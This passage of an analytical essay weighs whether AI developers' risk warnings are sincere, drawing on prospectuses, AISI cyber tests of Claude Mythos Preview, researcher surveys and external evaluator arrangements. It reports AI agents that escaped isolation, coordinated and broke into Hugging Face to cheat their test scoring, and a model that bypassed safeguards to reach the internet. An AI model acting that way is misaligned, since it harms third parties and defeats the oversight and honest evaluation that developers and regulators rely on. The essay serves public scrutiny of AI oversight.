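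In one respect the prospectus is gloomier than Amodei's essays. In November he wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small", whereas the prospectus says new models may arrive faster than the company can evaluate them and build safeguards. The statements are compatible, because the essay describes what careful developers could achieve and the prospectus describes what might go wrong. Lawyers' caution could also explain the difference. Risk factors rarely include probabilities, so readers can't use them to check Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%.

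OpenAI offers less to compare. In September Altman said that safety concerns would delay its share listing, according to Martin.

A company may also promise less when its promises are enforceable. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept another that it treated as the real one. This is an inconsistency between audiences, but a sincere company might do the same if it wanted to try strict rules without being sued whenever it changed them.

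*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what companies tell investors about AI. The researchers took 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and sorted both into 24 types of risk. Two Claude models did most of the sorting, and a human coder who checked samples largely agreed with them. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether its filings mentioned that type of risk.

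In 950 of the 1,901 cases (50%), the company disclosed the type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. In 845 cases, it disclosed the risk both times. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

One of the omitted harms followed Google's 2024 changes to its search engine, which cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed no risk of that type before or after. Its lawyers could have known about the harm and still left it out, because companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and this harm fell on Turkish publishers and their readers.

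The study is therefore evidence that companies omitted risks, not that they were insincere. Allmendinger and colleagues read the gaps as missing disclosure, not as violations of the law. They didn't examine what the companies believed or told anyone else. To show insincerity, a researcher would need to find a company that told a Senate committee disinformation was a grave danger to its business but left it out of its filings, or an internal memo that contradicted the filing. Disclosure doesn't prove sincerity either. Companies that had already disclosed the type of risk usually responded to an incident by leaving the passage unchanged or rewording it without adding specifics.

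The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company did not disclose fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for harms to society it stayed close to 100%. The sample excludes companies that were private at the time, including OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

These results make part of Anthropic's prospectus look unusual. In it, the company warned that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries, and that authoritarian governments could use AI for surveillance. Companies almost never disclose risks of this kind, and investors don't seem to demand that they do. The passages are some evidence that Anthropic's leaders wanted to tell investors the same thing they told everyone else. The leaders may also have thought that a company known for its concern about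 society should sound concerned.

### What have they given up?

Four days after Amodei's September essay, a columnist complained in TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that no company had said which model it would delay because of the new caution. By the end of November, Anthropic had publicly moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

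OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, and said it lost ground to competitors as a result. But the pause came after one of its models bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A company that cared only about lawsuits and regulators might also have paused after such a failure. If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic's delay is better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic was under less outside pressure to delay.

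A delay costs a company more when its competitors are close behind. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a new model would bring in $30 billion a year, releasing it six weeks late would postpone about $3.5 billion of sales. An insincere company would accept that only if it expected to gain as much from the announcement.

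The announcement may have raised Anthropic's share price. If it accounted for even a fortieth of that day's rise, it was worth roughly $3.5 billion to shareholders. But The Business Times describes the rise as a rebound from a fall the week before.

The main confounder is that outsiders don't know what Anthropic would have done otherwise. It may not have been ready to start training in November anyway. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to add more than 100 others, including some who had led work on making models more capable. These moves are harder to fake than a start date. Diario TI reports that the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. With that many problems to fix, it might have needed the six-week delay to protect the model from theft, even if it had no fear of catastrophe.

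Employees have sometimes risked more, relative to what they own, than their companies have. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in shares. Those shares were the great majority of his wealth. OpenAI later dropped the terms and he kept the shares, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars when he left Anthropic to warn about AI.

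A person is unlikely to risk most of his savings for a warning he doesn't believe. He might gain a public reputation or a job at a non-profit, but few such jobs pay as well as one at a frontier developer. The sacrifice is therefore good evidence that he is sincere. It is much weaker evidence about the executives at his former employer. Kokotajlo and Coxon left partly because they thought their employers weren't acting on the danger. Their departures also can't show what the typical employee thinks, since the people who stayed may have disagreed with them, or agreed but needed the income more.

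### Would the proposed rules bind the speaker?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published his outline of a federal law, and Altman and Brockman published a shorter proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. VandeHei and Allen compare the two and add that Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and that Microsoft's head of AI said there was "no path forward without regulation". Neither of the last two statements would require anything specific of the person who made it, so they pass the test only weakly.

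The law Amodei proposes would apply to Anthropic. Regulators could block it from training, using or releasing a model they thought too dangerous, and outside evaluators would work inside the company under a system modelled on bank supervision. Some of the rules are stricter than Anthropic's current practice, such as a longer wait before a new model can help build the next one. thezvi argues that the company's evaluators don't yet have the full employee-like access it promised, which the law would make compulsory.

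A rule that binds the leading company can still protect its lead. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in January and a competitor matches it in April. If each had to wait 90 days before using its model for research, Anthropic could start in April and the competitor in July, so Anthropic would still be three months ahead. Both would lose time to a developer that the law didn't reach, such as one in China. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten export controls, including through closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. The bills would burden chip-makers and Chinese developers, not Anthropic.

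His proposal is therefore mixed evidence of sincerity. It would limit what Anthropic can do, and Sacks's charge that start-ups couldn't afford such rules doesn't apply to a law that covers only frontier companies. But the essay doesn't say how capable a model would have to be before regulators could stop it. A company making such a proposal might expect the threshold to be set where its competitors would reach it first, or expect Congress to weaken the law before passing it.

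OpenAI's proposal would limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities and have developers show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between four equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

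The limit on superintelligence would barely restrict OpenAI today, because nobody has built a superintelligence. A threshold based on monitoring could restrict it much sooner, because OpenAI says its models are getting harder to track. Perplexity depends on the text a model has to predict and on how the model divides that text into pieces, so a developer that chose both could make a model look further from the limit than it was. But OpenAI published its own progress on the measure even though competitors could learn from it, which a company hoping to hide its position would not have done.

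OpenAI also wants common standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind careless ones. Altman admitted that the details were still to come, and in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* he says that limits on AI are "not a natural position for me to be excited about". In a second blog post in 2015, he called on governments to regulate superhuman AI and wrote that ideally regulation would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys. That is closer to what a strategic speaker would request, since most founders would count themselves among the good guys.

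Politics is the main confounder. The Business Times reports that sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections made a safety law more likely. A company that expects to be regulated has a reason to propose rules it can accept, whether or not it fears its own models. Requests for regulation made when no law was likely are better evidence of what a company believes. Amodei, for example, was arguing for regulation by July 2023, when he testified to the Senate.

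### Did the warnings change with the contracts?

In early 2026 Anthropic lost its Pentagon work, while OpenAI, Google and xAI gained access to classified networks. If dependence on government contracts shapes warnings, the companies' statements should then have diverged. Anthropic would have had less reason to stress the Chinese threat or to keep quiet about faults in its models, and the other three would have had more reason to do both.

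Amodei became more insistent about the dangers of AI in general. In January, before the break with the Pentagon, he called the coming period a turbulent rite of passage in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), but he also warned against "doomerism" and criticised people who had demanded extreme action in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify it. By September he was calling on companies to slow down, and by November he wanted the government to be able to halt a model's training.

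But OpenAI moved in the same direction while it had a Pentagon contract. In March 2025 it had asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, and by November 2026 it was proposing limits on superintelligence. Hassabis and Musk, whose companies had also gained military business, supported the September call for a slower pace. A common cause is a simpler explanation for these positions than the contracts are.

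Amodei also kept warning about China after losing the Pentagon's business. In November he argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This counts against the idea that he gave such warnings mainly to please the Pentagon, but he had other uses for them, such as arguing for export controls and against a complete pause.

A proper study would compare the size of the changes, using difference-in-differences. Suppose readers who don't know the speaker rate how alarming each company's statements are on a scale from 0 to 10. If Anthropic's average rose from 5 to 8 after it lost the contract, and the other companies' average rose from 3 to 6, both rose by 3 points, so the estimated effect of losing the contract is zero. If the other companies' average had risen only from 3 to 4, the estimated effect would be 2 points.

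The method assumes that all the companies' warnings would have changed by the same amount if the contracts had stayed as they were. To make this plausible, researchers would need to rate warnings about China, future AI and the company's own products separately. They would also need several years of statements from before the break and a clear date on which the change began. The January essay is a poor baseline because the Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions since the autumn. Anthropic also lost the contract because of what it said and refused to sign, so its warnings may have caused the loss rather than resulted from it.

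The other three companies are a poor comparison group. They were gaining contracts while Anthropic lost one, so an estimate would combine the effect of losing a contract with the effect of gaining one. They had also just seen what happened to a supplier that refused the Pentagon's terms, which could have changed what they said even if their own contracts had stayed the same.

Four companies are too few to show that contracts have an effect. Even if contracts had none, Anthropic would have a one-in-four chance of showing the largest change. Researchers would need 20 comparable companies to reduce that chance to one in twenty, but there are fewer than 20 frontier developers.

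A company that became more alarmed after July 2026 may simply have been responding to evidence from that month's security incidents. Martin lists the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents first among the reasons concern about AI spread that summer. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its own models. These incidents gave every developer new grounds for alarm, though not equally, since OpenAI had the most to explain.

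Researchers could partly solve this problem by comparing changes between topics as well as between companies. The July incidents should have affected warnings about uncontrolled AI much more than warnings about China. Suppose Anthropic's warnings about China fell from 6 to 5 while the other companies' rose from 6 to 7. That gap of 2 would be hard to attribute to Hugging Face, and would suggest that military customers encourage companies to warn about China. Nobody has published such a comparison, and with only four companies it would be suggestive at best.

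Planned share sales make the timing of a warning even harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, three months after the Pentagon's designation and several weeks before the July incidents. OpenAI was also preparing to list. A company preparing to list has reason both to excite investors and to protect itself by disclosing every danger, while its lawyers try to limit what its executives say in public. By the time of Amodei's September essay, Anthropic had lost a military customer, applied to sell shares and admitted that its models had broken into other companies' systems.

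The cleanest period to study is therefore March to May 2026, after the designation and before the draft prospectus, though Anthropic must have been preparing the prospectus during part of it. Its most prominent warning of that period came in April and was about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was new, and Anthropic would have had good reason to warn about it even if the Pentagon had still been a customer.

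## Have the warnings been borne out by people with less at stake?

Officials could check whether Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview was right without first settling why the company gave it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, could try the model for itself. Such a test can't show whether a warning was sincere, since either kind of warning, strategic or sincere, can be true or false. But once outsiders have confirmed a danger, officials deciding how to respond have much less need to know the speaker's motive.

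Suppose two officials both put the chance of some danger at 30% before a developer warns about it. One believes that nine developers in ten are sincere, so she raises her estimate to 81%. The other thinks this developer would have given the warning whatever it knew, so he stays at 30%. An outside laboratory then runs a test that is positive for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the result is positive, her estimate rises to 97% and his to 79%, which narrows the gap between them from 51 points to 18. A second positive result from an independent laboratory would bring both estimates to at least 97%. If the first result were negative instead, her estimate would fall to 32% and his to 5%.

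This assumes that the laboratory doesn't care which answer it gets, and that there is something to test.

### What AISI found in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, along with Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), written for the company, called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic said that within a few weeks it had used the model to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave technical details for only some of them, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, so outsiders at first had to take the total on trust. Although Anthropic set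 aside $100 million in free usage, it was also selling the model to Glasswing participants, so the warning could also serve as an advertisement.

Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, explains that AISI's job was to test whether Mythos Preview was a real step forward in hacking ability, not to judge Anthropic's motives. AISI had run the same kinds of test since 2023, so it could compare the model with older ones.

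AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of a set of expert-level security puzzles, of a kind that no model could solve before April 2025. On easier puzzles it had little or no lead over other recent models. It didn't finish a second simulated attack, which involved industrial equipment.

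A month later AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer version completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. The rise from three to six on the company network is weak evidence of improvement, because if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap at least that large would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The industrial result is better evidence, because no model had completed that simulation before.

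OpenAI, a competitor with no interest in promoting Anthropic's model, built one with some of the same abilities. In February, AISI estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" that pace, though it's unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

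Sceptics mostly disputed how far these results apply to real networks. AISI's simulations had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, concluded that it was still unclear whether the model was the fundamental threat Anthropic described. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* called the findings more nuanced than the hype. Jowers, in a post for the security consultancy Airbus Protect, advised security teams to look past the marketing to the burden such tools would create for them (Jowers (2026), *Mythos or mirage*). The software developer Simon Willison, however, thought AISI's analysis supported Anthropic's claims (Willison (2026), *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*).

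These readings are compatible. AISI confirmed that the model could take over a small, poorly defended network, which is a serious danger because many organisations have such networks. AISI didn't check Anthropic's count of unknown flaws. If Anthropic overstated the threat to banks or governments with good defences, AISI's tests would not have shown this.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Developers have also warned that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its new model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model posed this danger, although it hadn't established that it did.

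A randomised trial that year came close to testing it. Researchers asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to work through a series of biology tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and others with only the internet. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of the AI group (about four of 77 people) and 6.6% of the others (about five of 76).

The result is evidence against any claim that those models would turn large numbers of novices into competent biologists, but so few people finished that it can't rule out a smaller effect. If AI had doubled the success rate, about ten people in the AI group would have finished instead of five, and a gap that size would arise by chance nearly one time in five even if AI made no difference. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as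 likely, but anything from 0.74 to 2.6 times fitted the data reasonably well.

The trial also tested models that are now well over a year old, on people who may have lacked the manual skill to use good advice. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a pathogen to building with Lego without instructions. He says the order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece ruins the result. A trained biologist with a good laboratory has fewer of these problems, so AI might help her more or less than it helped the novices.

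Anthropic's warning that it cannot rule out the danger is still correct, since the trial can't rule it out either, but it is a very weak claim. A developer that wants outsiders to be able to check its warnings should say whom it expects a model to help, and how much.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control, to investigate. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another in a test of hacking ability, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test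 calculated their scores and how to cheat it.

The victim, the developer and the outside investigators agree that the break-in happened, and it embarrassed OpenAI. The break-in is good evidence for the warning that models can pursue a goal in ways their developers didn't intend and can harm strangers in the process. It is much weaker evidence for warnings about extinction, because the agents were trying to get a better score and OpenAI was able to contain them.

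Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted some non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing its comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but acknowledged that some of their decisions reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. If that worry skewed the report, it probably understates how bad the incident was.

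### What researchers outside the companies believe

No experiment can test a warning of human extinction. The closest thing to an outside check is to survey AI researchers who have no company to promote, as the research group AI Impacts has done since 2016.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. It asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". (The English wording comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question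 from the 2023 survey.) The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% a year earlier.

When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. So about a quarter gave answers roughly within Amodei's range of 10% to 25%, another quarter were at or above the top of it, and half were below it. The comparison is rough because his estimate was for AI destroying humanity, while the survey also counted a permanent loss of human power. Still, his figure is not unusual among respondents, most of whom don't work for companies like his. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents staff at frontier developers, which publish less than they used to.

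The main doubt is whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post about the 2023 survey, the safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what would follow if they were three times as likely to reply. The true share giving at least 10% that year would have been about 20%, not 40%. The same correction would reduce the 51% in the newer survey to 26%, which is still a lot of researchers.

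Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, looked for self-selection bias in the 2023 survey and found that most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but they couldn't measure how worried the non-respondents were. Self-selection can matter. The audience at a Harvard event about existential risk gave an average answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question before the discussion began.

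The answers also depend on the question. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* objects that this survey had a response rate of 4%. But the two surveys' results don't conflict, since somebody can give extinction a 10% chance and worry more about something likelier. AI Impacts' own respondents showed a similar pattern. When asked about the next thirty years, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. They also disagreed about how fast AI should develop, with 34% wanting it to go faster and the same share wanting it to go more slowly.

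All of this is evidence about what researchers believe, and they could all be wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual methods of checking such estimates don't work well here. Engineers can calculate the risk of a reactor accident because they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the odds of each, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model. A forecast with a date and a measurable outcome is easier to judge. More than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put a 10% chance on AI causing over a million deaths, or losses above $100 billion, within five years if developers add no further safeguards (NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*). That outcome includes a financial crash with losses that large, even if nobody dies.

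### Dissenters have interests too

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, and has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 50%. Bengio now campaigns about it too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%, in a table where the highest estimate is 99.9%.

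Alexander points out that LeCun, who is not worried about AI, runs a $3 billion AI company. LeCun has an interest in reassuring the public, and he also gains if investors doubt that his competitors' language models are as powerful as those companies claim. But he held these views before he founded his company, just as Amodei held his before founding Anthropic. People outside the industry who warn about AI also have interests. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano says he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a non-profit, and non-profits that work on a danger raise money more easily when donors fear it.

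Khlaaf objects to the claims themselves. She told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and that people who predict extinction have to be able to prove or disprove it. Her employer, the AI Now Institute, campaigns against the power of AI companies, but her argument doesn't depend on who makes it. The argument is strong against precise probabilities of extinction, though officials may still have to act on a danger they can't measure. It has little force against Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview, which AISI could have refuted but partly confirmed.

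### Who pays the evaluators, and who lets them in?

Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, and Altman quickly made the same promise for OpenAI. But Reuters reports that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, mainly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

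Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the conditions for METR and for SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Apollo's terms appear in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, an issue of the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase.

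| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk staff see, but no customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
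| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. Apollo, for example, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

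In all three cases the developer chose the evaluator and decides what it sees, so an evaluator depends on a developer much as a developer depends on a government. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's public disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

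Money is another problem. Most evaluators are non-profits, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who will pay for their work. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate, but OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, another of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion. Although Goodfire reportedly declined, an evaluator that might sell itself to the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

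The size of the evaluation team also matters. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security consultant Jacob Krell says that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

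A government institute such as AISI doesn't need a developer's money, but it relies on developers' cooperation for early access. It may also belong to a government that wants to buy what it is testing. In February 2025 the British department that runs AISI signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. A department that has already bought a model may not want to hear about its faults, while an institute whose budget grows with public concern might prefer alarming results. In its report on Mythos Preview, AISI confirmed the ability and explained what its tests couldn't show, so neither bias is clearly present.

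The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted nuclear power in the United States and judged whether it was safe. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the safety work to a separate body. A government could similarly separate its AI evaluators from the officials who sign the contracts. AISI's arrangement is closer to that separation than the Pentagon's, in which the buyer also asks vendors to forecast their own models' risks.

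### Would access, audits or legal protection help?

A developer can hide a bad result most easily when officials don't know the result exists. In the earlier example of verifiable disclosure, where half of all developers never ran a danger test, those that scored above 59 out of 100 stayed silent, and officials couldn't tell them apart from developers with no result to report. If officials knew that 99 developers in 100 had run the test, only those that scored above 91 would stay silent. An evaluator inside the company can have this effect without publishing any secrets, by reporting that a test took place and that the company withheld the result.

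METR's right to dispute redactions in public and Apollo's right to report a refusal therefore matter more than they may seem to. These rights are less effective if companies often redact for good reasons, because readers can't treat every gap as a sign of bad news. Access also has to begin early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to gain from wider use of embedded evaluators, but this claim is easy to check against the dates. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the following day, warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators' findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

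A law requiring audits would remove the developer's power to end them, but it would do less good if developers still chose and paid the auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire their own pollution auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories polluted less. A government could fund AI audits in the same way, through a levy on developers. AI audits would be harder to check, however, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is safe, whereas a second inspector can measure the correct value of a pollution reading. There are also few qualified evaluators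 to assign.

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. More than 200 researchers, including Hinton, had already signed a letter asking that evaluators be protected from retaliation and have control over their findings.

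Even modest legal protection for engineers who report defects could make disclosing a defect more profitable for a developer than hiding it. In the earlier contract example, hiding a defect paid as long as the chance of exposure was below 29%. Suppose a defect has a 10% chance of coming to light on its own, and three engineers know about it. If each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the total chance of exposure is 23%, and hiding it still pays. If legal protection raises each engineer's chance to 15%, the total rises to 45%, and hiding it no longer pays. With a contract worth twice as much, hiding and disclosing the defect would be about equally profitable at that 45% chance.

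California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Military work is harder for outsiders to check, because an engineer who knows of a fault on a classified network can't lawfully tell a journalist, or an evaluator who lacks a security clearance, though she may be able to go to an inspector general or Congress. METR's access to Anthropic doesn't solve this problem, because it excludes customer data. If the Pentagon bought Claude again, METR could study the model but couldn't see what the military was doing with it.
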